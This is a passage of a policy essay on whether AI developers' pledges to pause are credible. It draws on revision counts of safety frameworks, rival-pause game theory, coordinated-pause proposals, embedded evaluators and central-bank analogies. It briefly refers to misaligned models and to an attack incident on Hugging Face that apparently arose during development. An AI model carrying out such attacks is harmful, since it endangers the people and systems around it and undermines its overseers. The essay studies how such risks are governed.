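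Timing is one clue to whether Anthropic learned something new or backed away from a commitment that had become too burdensome. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating junior researchers' work, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". The threshold was therefore near when Anthropic removed the clause. But crossing it would have required a written case about the dangers of a misaligned model, and Anthropic had already published much of one, so the immediate burden of keeping the old policy seems modest. The thresholds with more demanding requirements were further off.

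The other clue is the direction of the changes. Some made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes in 2025, and in April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, the power to demand an external review of its risk reports. But on the main question of when the company must stop, the changes consistently gave it more freedom. A reader who thinks the case for stopping unilaterally has weakened since 2023 can see this as honest learning, but the record would look much the same if the company had just become less willing to stop.

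Anthropic seems to have lost standing with the people who cared most. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which the company had once counted as its closest ally. Investors were more favorable, at least toward limited restraint, since the share price jumped on news of the delay.

### What the others promised

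Anthropic had the strongest safety commitments to retreat from. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper from the research group SaferAI, scored twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8, and the median was 18. A company that matched the industry's best commitment on every criterion would still have scored only 54.

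These scores rate only what companies have published. A company earns points for writing a commitment down even if it later ignores it, and loses points for leaving careful practices unpublished, so the scores can't show who would stop. They are useful for comparing halt clauses, because a missing or optional clause can't require a company to stop. Most of the twelve developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. OpenAI's promise to halt work on a model at its "critical" level and Meta's promise to stop developing one were among the firmer examples, and xAI's "may" was among the weakest.

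Several developers also judged their own risks relative to their competitors', which the assessors feared could lower standards everywhere. The evaluation soon became outdated, because Anthropic replaced the highest-scoring policy, which still contained a unilateral pause, less than three months later.

### Counting the changes

To measure how these documents have changed, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever each company had published to explain its revisions. Seven of the developers had issued at least two labelled versions. For each of twelve pairs of successive versions, Zhu took every commitment in the older text, from "we must" down to "we may", and looked for its counterpart in the newer one. The comparison produced 710 rows, including commitments that appeared only in the newer text.

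Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the duty was, how much the company would disclose, or what had to follow from a result. New wording with the same force did not count. Zhu then checked whether the company's own account of the revision was enough to tell a reader that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

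A company's changelog might mention a change to its safeguard requirements without making clear whether they had become stricter or looser. Zhu counted such a change as undisclosed under the strict test and disclosed under the lenient one. The study found that companies had failed to identify 64 per cent of their material changes under the strict test and 30 per cent under the lenient one. Excluding new commitments, 75 per cent of the material changes weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a list of recommendations.

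| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | New | Undisclosed, strict test | Undisclosed, lenient test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, draft to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
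| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions together | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published | No account published |

On the strict test, companies also failed to disclose a larger share of the weakenings (70 per cent) than of the strengthenings (52 per cent). Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write a changelog may simply be proudest of what they have added.

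Anthropic fully disclosed that it had ended its pause promise, and Zhu counts this as an announced change because the company explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments. But Anthropic's account did not identify two other changes in the same revision, version 3.0. The company dropped a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards, and it moved its promises about security audits to a separate compliance document. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest.

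Some of the other changes made a usable trigger vague. Google DeepMind had defined a threshold for AI-driven research as "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress from its 2020–2024 rates. In version 3.0 it dropped the number and the dates, leaving only "historical rates", while announcing that it had sharpened its definitions. OpenAI's second version allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI announced that change but did not mention a footnote under which smaller or modified versions of a model below its "high" threshold will ordinarily need no extra safeguards.

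Zhu's percentages are less certain than their precision suggests. A Claude model coded the cases first, and Zhu then checked the disputed and uncertain ones against the texts. No second person coded anything independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments, they agreed almost perfectly with the study on which changes were material. On whether the company had disclosed a change, agreement was only about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Nearly all of the disagreement was over changes that a company had half disclosed. The strict figure of 64 per cent depends on how the coder classifies those changes, while the lenient figure of 30 per cent barely does, so the lower figure is safer to rely on.

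The rates also depend on the unit of counting. Dividing one commitment into three makes undisclosed changes look more common if the company described them together, and when Zhu counted whole sections of a document instead, the rates fell to 49 and 20 per cent. Changes that strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others counted as weakenings, though leaving them out reduces the share of weakenings only to 70 per cent. All the models that did the coding came from Anthropic, one of the companies under study. Zhu, who already had a view about the answer, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputes.

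The count also gives every change equal weight. Removing the pause counts the same as dropping one item from a list of things to monitor, so a framework with many weakenings could still restrain its developer more than one that lost only its most important clause. There is also no comparable figure for banks or airlines to show whether 30 per cent is unusually high.

### The White House commitments

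The voluntary commitments that companies made to the Biden administration from July 2023 offer a rare chance to check whether AI companies kept their public promises, though none of the commitments was to pause. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 signatories on eight commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

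The scoring used only public information, so a zero means that a company published no evidence of keeping the promise. Some firms may have protected their weights well without saying how. The commitment to protect model weights is the one most closely connected to pause pledges, because inadequate security is one of the most common reasons that frameworks give for holding a model back. If a company does not show how it protects its weights, outsiders cannot tell whether that condition has been met.

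### Sorting the promises

The table sorts some of these promises by the four outcomes used for the central banks. A company that complied with its policy by rewriting it is listed as having changed the condition.

| Promise | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | Removed in February 2026, never used | Condition changed |
| Anthropic, 2023: full tests every three months | Three days late in 2024; interval then doubled | Promise broken, then condition changed |
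| Anthropic, 2023: define the next level's tests in advance | Dropped about seven weeks before it fell due | Condition changed |
| Anthropic, 2024: stricter safeguards unless a model is clearly below a threshold | Applied in May 2025 despite doubt | Condition met, promise kept |
| Anthropic, 2026: better in-house testing of its filters by January 2027 | Finished in October 2026, by its own assessment | Condition met, promise kept |
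| OpenAI, 2023: safeguards for dangerous models | Exception for careless rivals added in 2025 | Condition changed |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: act when AI research roughly doubles in speed | Number removed the same year | Condition changed |
| xAI, 2025: outside experts test its safeguards | Replaced within months, without explanation | Condition changed |

No developer in this table used an escape clause. Anthropic had two that covered reckless competitors, but it rewrote its policy so that it would not need them. A central bank that wants to raise its rate early has to do so on a particular day, in front of traders who know what it promised, but a developer can amend its framework months ahead, when no model is waiting on the decision and few people are reading, and then comply with the new text. The one clear breach in the table was trivial and is known only because the company admitted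 it.

Whether Anthropic broke its promise to pause is a close call. It could count as broken if the staff's assurances were part of the promise, and many of the people who heard them think so. But going by the published text, as with the banks, the company changed a condition it had always reserved the right to change.

The table also leaves out restraint that nobody had promised. Anthropic's policy did not require it to suspend training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, and Amodei presented the winter delay as voluntary. In less than a year, the company dropped its promise to pause and slowed down twice without having promised to, though only briefly so far.

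## Can a developer promise to stop when its rivals have not?

Anthropic explained that it gave up its pledge to pause because its rivals might keep going. Central banks do not have this problem. If the Federal Reserve promises to hold its rate near zero for two years, no competing institution can raise it. The Swiss National Bank came closest to having a rival, because the European Central Bank's bond purchases made its exchange-rate floor more expensive to defend, but nobody else could issue francs. If an AI developer stops work on a dangerous model, it may lose customers and researchers to other companies, and one of them may build a similar model a few months later anyway.

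In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

### Two companies and a table

Suppose two equally advanced companies each find that their next model is dangerous and must decide whether to pause. In this example, which uses invented figures, a company that continues while the other pauses gains a lead worth 4, and the one that paused loses 4. If both continue, the danger is equivalent to a loss of 6. If only one continues, the danger is still equivalent to a loss of 5, because one dangerous model is enough to cause a catastrophe. If both pause, neither gains or loses anything.

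Much of the danger falls on people outside the companies, so a company may count only part of it. The table shows one company's results when it counts all of the danger and when it counts half.

| This company | Its rival | Result, counting all the danger | Result, counting half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0 | 0 |
| Continues | Pauses | 4 − 5 = −1 | 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 |
| Pauses | Continues | −4 − 5 = −9 | −4 − 2.5 = −6.5 |
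| Continues | Continues | −6 | −3 |

If the rival continues, the company does better by continuing too, even if it counts all of the danger, because it loses 4 by pausing alone and removes only 1 of the 6 units of danger. Pausing alone makes sense only if it removes more danger than the company loses by being overtaken. That could be true of a company far ahead of its rivals, since it can pause for a while without losing its lead, and its rivals can't yet build anything as dangerous.

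If the rival pauses, a company's best choice depends on how much of the danger it counts. A company that counts all of it would get −1 by continuing, so it prefers to pause. If both companies count all of it, a joint pause is stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. A company that counts half the danger gains 1.5 by continuing while its rival pauses. Two such companies will both continue and get −3 each, although both would be better off if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and companies in it need some penalty for continuing, whereas companies in a stag hunt only need to trust each other.

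Whether companies can trust each other to pause depends on what they can observe. Suppose a company that counts all the danger cannot observe its rival, and thinks there is a probability p that the rival is secretly continuing. On average, pausing gives it −9p and continuing gives it −1 − 5p, so pausing is better only if p is below one in four. Even a company that would welcome a joint pause should therefore continue unless it is more than 75 per cent sure its rival has paused. That confidence is harder to reach with more rivals. A company that is 95 per cent sure that each of six rivals has paused, and treats their decisions as independent, is only about 74 per cent sure that all six have.

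Observation also helps in the prisoner's dilemma, because it lets companies punish each other. If the table describes one month of a long pause, a company that resumes work gains 1.5 in the first month. Once its rival notices and resumes too, the first company loses 3 every month. That should deter it, unless a month's head start decides the race.

A company can also pause first and hope that others follow. If the rival can see the pause and takes all the danger into account, its best response is to pause as well. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic relies on a similar effect. In his November essay, he writes that companies become much more interested in one of Anthropic's practices when recruits who turned them down say it drew them to Anthropic. Soon after Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI did the same, but that is a much smaller concession than stopping work. Jakub Pachocki,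 OpenAI's chief scientist, went further and said he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). A company that pauses first and misjudges its rival gets the worst result in the table, −9, so it has good reason to start with a pause short enough to recover from.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

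Anthropic sets out its promises about competitors in an appendix to version 3.4 of its policy. Two of them can delay development, and both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Which of the two applies depends on the state of the competition.

| Anthropic's rivals | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| None will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
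| Some have one or soon will, and all of them can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| Some have one or soon will, and at least one of them cannot make that argument | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the situation that worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy, and it is probably the most dangerous of the three. In that situation, the company has said only that it would strongly consider pausing.

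Uncertainty also favours continuing development. The promise in the top row applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no rival is close, and the next one only if it has "strong evidence" about every relevant rival's safety. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Its 2024 policy favoured caution when the evidence was unclear, which is why Anthropic applied stricter safeguards in 2025 despite its uncertainty. Anthropic has now declared the research threshold met, based on models it expects to build, so the remaining question may be how close its rivals are.

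Anthropic has made it harder to use rivals as an excuse to continue. If it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies continuing partly by pointing to the risk that rivals would pose anyway, it must publish what it knows about them and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The chief executive and one other officer can normally approve the risk report, but if that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. These steps cannot force a pause, but they leave a record that critics can check later.

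OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Releases are public, so this trigger is easier to check than whether a company has a lead, although people can still disagree about which safeguards are comparable. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could lead them all to loosen their requirements, and each company that did so would give the others another reason to follow.

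Amodei also ties the limits of pacing to a rival, China. In September, he promised that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI". He did not say how much of that lead the country could safely give up.

### What counts as a lead?

If a company would break an unconditional promise to stop, it is more honest to promise to stop only if its rivals do too. Judging by the table, most companies would break the unconditional promise. But rivals usually continue, so a company that makes the conditional promise may rarely have to stop.

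Under its clause, Anthropic still promises, in Carlsmith's terms, to burn a lead, though not to drop out of the race. The value of this promise depends on how large the lead is and when it stops being "significant". Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and its rivals keep working at full speed. It can delay for at most two months if a two-month lead is no longer significant, or three if the limit is one month. The policy gives no number, and the company has to estimate its lead without seeing its rivals' unreleased models. When a delay is expensive, it will be tempted to believe that its rivals are close behind, though it may then find it awkward to tell investors that they are far behind.

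The American lead over China is no easier to measure. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities count, how large the lead must be and how long it must last. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the country's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than being a few months ahead in research. If the lead is measured in compute, a year of slower research might reduce it very little, because the United States would still have the chips, and better models would make each chip more useful. The same year could erase a lead measured in months of research.

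Amodei seems to think there is room to slow down. He has written that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports. Someone who measures the lead in months could conclude from the same evidence that America can't spare any time. "Lead" is therefore a vague trigger, even when the people using it are sincere.

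A competitor clause makes a pledge a more truthful account of what the company will do, but it gives outsiders less to rely on. An engineer who joins Anthropic because of its policy can count on a delay if the company is clearly ahead or its rivals are clearly careful, but not in a close race with careless companies, when she might want one most.

### Promises that depend on each other

Companies could make their pauses conditional on one another. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes such a scheme for frontier developers. Testers evaluate each frontier model for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, developing or deploying similar models, and publishing related research. It also restricts access to similar models already on the market. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same. All of them resume only after analysing the danger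 and meeting agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to coordinate a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree in advance to pause together. They could also hire the same auditor, which would test all their models and notify every developer if one failed, or a law could require them to run the tests and pause if a model failed. A shared auditor would help with trust, because each developer would learn of a rival's failure from someone other than the rival. But the auditor would still need to check whether every developer had paused.

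Sharing the pause also makes it easier for a company to report bad results. A company that pledges alone has a strong reason not to look too hard for dangerous abilities, because finding one stops only its own work. Under coordinated pausing, its closest rivals stop too. However, only developers of "similar" models must stop, and Alaga and Schuett do not define "similar". A company with a somewhat weaker model might be free to continue and catch up. They also do not define the danger threshold, which they call one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme.

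A later proposal would bypass the companies and ask their researchers to pledge directly. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) suggests that each signatory promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees from each frontier laboratory sign. N and K are still to be decided. Signatories could take leave, refuse to work on anything except safety, or walk out. The seven laboratories would be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A website would publish each laboratory's number of signatories without identifying the laboratory, and would reveal people's names only if the condition was met.

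The trigger is a number that anyone could check if they trusted the website, and nobody has to give anything up until enough others have signed. But signing is much easier than walking out. When the condition is met, each signatory must decide whether to risk a job, and some foreign employees in the United States would have 60 days to find a new visa sponsor. The condition also requires N signatures at every laboratory, so it can't be met until the laboratory with the most reluctant staff reaches N. That could easily be a laboratory in China, where researchers may face consequences beyond losing their jobs. Leaving out the Chinese laboratories would make the condition easier to meet, but it might put off Western researchers, who would be stopping while their Chinese colleagues continued.

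The proposal is offered for others to take up, and argues that it would be useful even if it were never triggered. Many sign-ups would show that many researchers are willing to make a sacrifice. Few sign-ups would weaken the case for leaving the industry to regulate itself, though they might only mean that people did not trust the website with their names.

### Why companies cannot simply agree

Competition law is an obstacle to some of these schemes. Rivals that agree to hold back products can keep prices high and newcomers out, so such agreements face strict legal scrutiny. A pact to delay new models would look much the same from outside. Alaga and Schuett identify antitrust law as the obstacle that most needs solving, and suggest that involving a third party could ease some concerns. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government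 support.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He is right about anything a company can do alone, such as giving evaluators access or delaying its own model, but an explicit agreement among companies to slow down may require legislation or an exemption first.

Critics suspect the companies' motives. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that the company calling for a slower race is currently in the lead. A joint slowdown might well keep the leading companies ahead, whatever they intended. Critics of the exemption and supporters of pacing could both accept a legal limit that applies to everyone. It would not depend on a private agreement, and the government could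 punish a company that ignored it.

### Washington and Beijing

The Trump administration did not want to slow the industry down because it feared that the United States would lose its advantage over China. Trump answered the September calls with a string of posts on Truth Social, and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with him. By the end of the month the White House had its voluntary accord, whose terms Basu summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

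The government could stop a company when it chose to. According to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026), in June the government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. So in 2026 American companies had some reason to fear being forced to stop, but they could not expect the government to hold their rivals to a joint halt.

According to Parekh, China did not take up the proposal either. Later in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would not limit anyone's research, but it might give each government a little more information about what the other is doing, and the two-company example shows how important that information is.

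Amodei's plan for working with authoritarian governments starts with the agreement he thinks is most feasible, a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Shared testing of models before release comes next, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. Satellites could count missile silos, but they cannot see what a data centre is computing. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic overall, though less so about regulation within one country than about international restraint.

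### What carries over from central banks

A developer differs from a central bank mainly in having rivals, but also in who sets its goals. Congress gives the Federal Reserve its goals, and the Fed must answer to Congress even after it changes its guidance. A developer largely sets its own goals and can revise them along with its promises. Amodei has compared Anthropic's embedded evaluators to the supervisors inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

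A developer's reputation is also a weaker restraint than a central bank's, because the most important trigger in its pledge may come only once. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, found the same weakness when they asked how the United States could convince other countries that it would never use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. States usually hold one another to their word through repeated dealings, which might end if one of them became overwhelmingly powerful. The gains from breaking the promise could also be too large for any loss of reputation to outweigh, and a government's intentions might change as its power grew. Much the same could be true of a developer that expects to win the race permanently.

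A central bank can correct many of its mistakes, though painfully, by changing interest rates later, but nobody can recall a stolen model or the weapons advice it has given. A developer's loss of trust afterwards doesn't repair that kind of harm, so a pause pledge has to work the first time.

Several lessons from central banking still apply despite these differences. A developer will be tempted to break its promise once it has benefited from making it, and competition makes the temptation stronger. The exact wording determines what the developer has committed to do, but people will hear a firmer promise than the one it wrote. Anthropic's staff and critics are no more likely to remember an appendix about competitors than Australians were to remember the conditions on their central bank's guidance that interest rates would stay low until 2024.

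Canada's experience suggests that a bank can use an escape clause without much damage, but this lesson applies only partly to AI developers. The Bank of Canada published its inflation forecasts, so people could see why it had changed course. When a developer cites its rivals as the reason for not pausing, its evidence may consist of guesses about models that nobody outside those companies has seen.

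Most central banks have a good record of keeping their promises, but it offers less reassurance about AI developers, because those banks could keep their promises whatever anyone else did. That was harder for the Swiss National Bank, and it broke its promise. One case can't show what developers will do, but of the central bank cases, this one most resembles theirs.

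## What would make a pause pledge more believable?

A developer with rivals will face the same temptation to abandon its promise that led the Swiss National Bank to drop its floor, so a believable pledge needs more than good intentions. In the 1980s and 1990s, economists working on this problem for central banks proposed changing who makes the decision, what that person earns, or what happens if the promise is broken.

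### Remedies from monetary economics

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain from appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In Barro and Gordon's formula, with a = 1 and b = 2, a banker who shares society's weights chooses 2 per cent inflation. A banker who gives inflation five times as much weight chooses 0.4 per cent, and the public, knowing her preferences, expects no more than that.

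A banker who cares only about inflation will not adapt when conditions change. Suppose the benefit of surprise inflation, b, is 1 in half of all years and 3 in the other half, and the banker learns which only after the public has formed its expectations. Society would like a little more inflation in the years when b is 3, but this banker will never allow it. In this example, the best banker puts exactly five times as much weight on inflation as society does. Rogoff likewise found that the ideal banker puts "a large, but finite, weight" on inflation.

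| Who sets inflation | Inflation when b = 1 | Inflation when b = 3 | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banker with society's own weights | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| A banker who cares only about inflation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A banker who gives inflation five times society's weight | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| A banker with society's weights who forfeits 2 for each point of inflation | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The banker who loses 2 for each point of inflation has the kind of contract Walsh (1995) recommends in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*. It ties her rewards to actual inflation. The penalty equals the average benefit of surprise inflation, so on average she gains nothing by creating it, and the public expects zero inflation. She still allows more inflation in years when it is most beneficial. Walsh found that such a contract works even when the banker knows things the public does not. According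 to *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, a government can in the simplest case get the same result by setting the bank's target below the inflation rate the government wants. If it expects the bank to overshoot by 2 points, it sets the target 2 points below that rate.

Susanne Lohmann suggested in 1992 that the government appoint Rogoff's cautious banker but keep the power to overrule her at a fixed cost. Suppose that cost is 5. In the example, the government would gain 0.3 by overruling her when b is 1 and 2.9 when b is 3, so it does not overrule her. In a rare crisis with b at 10, she would choose 2 per cent inflation if left to herself, the government would want 10, and overruling her would gain it 32. Foreseeing this, she raises inflation to about 6.8 per cent, just enough that overruling her is not worth the cost, so the government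 never has to use its power. If the cost were below 2.9, she would also raise inflation in ordinary years when b is 3. She would not raise it even in the crisis if the cost were above 32.

Some AI developers have partial versions of Rogoff's banker. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, and OpenAI has an independent Safety and Security Committee on its foundation's board. But at both companies, managers normally decide first whether a model has crossed a threshold. Most companies have nobody in a comparable role. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the median developer scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

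Under a contract like Walsh's, executives would forfeit shares if their company passed a threshold without pausing. No developer appears to have announced one, and the shares that managers hold now reward them for continuing. The contract would also be hard to write, because nobody publishes a measure of danger the way a statistics office publishes inflation every month. The lowered target is easier to copy. A company that expects its managers to stretch a threshold can set it well short of the point where the danger begins. Anthropic's first policy did this with a fixed safety margin, which the company gave up in 2024.

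Developers have plenty of escape clauses but have done little to make them hard to use. Anthropic needs extra approvals before it can cite its rivals as a reason to continue, which takes some effort and perhaps brings some embarrassment, but rewriting the policy has usually been less burdensome. Making an escape clause harder to use does nothing unless amending the policy is at least as hard.

In a later article, Lohmann argued that the penalty for overriding an institution depends on its audience. Some departures damage the institution's credibility, while others go unnoticed or don't bother anyone enough to object. So for a pause pledge to be believable, the developer's audience has to be able to see what the developer did.

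### Letting an outsider see the evidence

Judging whether a trigger has been met requires access to the model before release. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. In his September essay, Amodei described having evaluators work inside the company as the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable.

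Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. On 15 October, it announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, desks, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only within categories of sensitive information that it defined beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

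The first big test of these terms came three weeks later, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know METR's main conclusions and roughly what was removed, but have to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

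Even so, the public learned something it could not have learned from the company. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report gave a figure of less than 2, while the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Only someone who had seen both versions, as METR had, could reveal the contradiction.

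OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Altman had promised employee-like access in September, and on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project with access to a few models, which it calls "not comparable" to an employee's access. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

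Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the stronger September pledge.

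The publication rules matter more for a pause. The assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can ask for delays and for redactions of confidential information. Apollo's terms bar OpenAI from redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. It can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a pause pledge mostly concerns those models. If Transluce found that one had crossed a threshold, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee, which receives the full report, but not the public.

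Neither company has made an evaluator the judge of a trigger. METR can contradict Anthropic in public, which makes outsiders more likely to notice a breach and so strengthens reputational enforcement, but it cannot stop a training run. Both companies also granted access voluntarily and could decline to renew it, and an evaluator will have that in mind when it writes an unfavorable report. A law requiring access would remove that worry. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to admit such evaluators. Amodei's November proposals for legislation also include such evaluators, and Anthropic aims to produce a plan by 15 December 2026 for how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

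### When the judge cannot tell

Good access to a company does not guarantee a clear answer about its progress. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen of its staff and studied its data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Using Anthropic's index of model ability, they estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

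Anthropic's threshold is a doubling. These figures would not trigger a pledge to pause once the evaluator had established a doubling, but they would trigger a pledge to pause unless the evaluator could rule one out. The outcome depends on the burden of proof, as it did in the arithmetic of repeated tests. If a pledge does not assign that burden, the developer can assign it after seeing the result.

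Placing the burden of proof on the developer also gives it a strong reason to fund better tests, because it must stop when the evidence is unclear. If it could continue in that case, it would gain from tests that are slow or inconclusive. Requiring it to stop will cause many false alarms, but a developer can limit the disruption by pausing only some of its work by default. While the evidence is unclear, it might keep a model out of research on its successor but go on training smaller models and serving customers.

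Somebody also has to decide how much confidence is enough to end the pause. Even a developer that cannot yet describe what the fix will be can promise not to resume until the judge who found the model dangerous is satisfied with the fix.

### Changing the promise in public

California and the European Union now regulate revisions to safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to send every update to the AI Office, which regulates general-purpose AI.

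California's law allows fines for a company that never publishes its framework or violates the one it published, but the maximum is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic's prospectus envisages a valuation of about $2 trillion. The law doesn't require a company to promise a pause, or to leave such a promise in its framework. A developer has thirty days after a change to explain it, so it can delete a clause first and explain afterwards. Anthropic maintains a separate compliance framework whose wording closely follows the statute, and it is unclear whether the fines would apply to promises that appear only in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

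Under the European code, each revision goes to an official who has the previous version. Signatories must also decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before proceeding with it, which is a kind of pause clause, but they write the standard of acceptability themselves. Companies can also show compliance with the EU's AI Act without signing the code. Sending a revision to an official does not inform the engineers and customers who relied on the old text.

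Neither system requires a list of what changed. Zhu, who counted how often companies leave material changes out of their own accounts of a revision, proposes making such a list compulsory. Companies left fewer changes unidentified when their accounts contained more separate items, but whether an account was labelled a changelog or written as an essay made no clear difference. A marked-up copy shows every edit but not which ones matter. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, for example, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes among 61 commitments. The company's written summaries alone left two of the five unidentified on Zhu's strict test.

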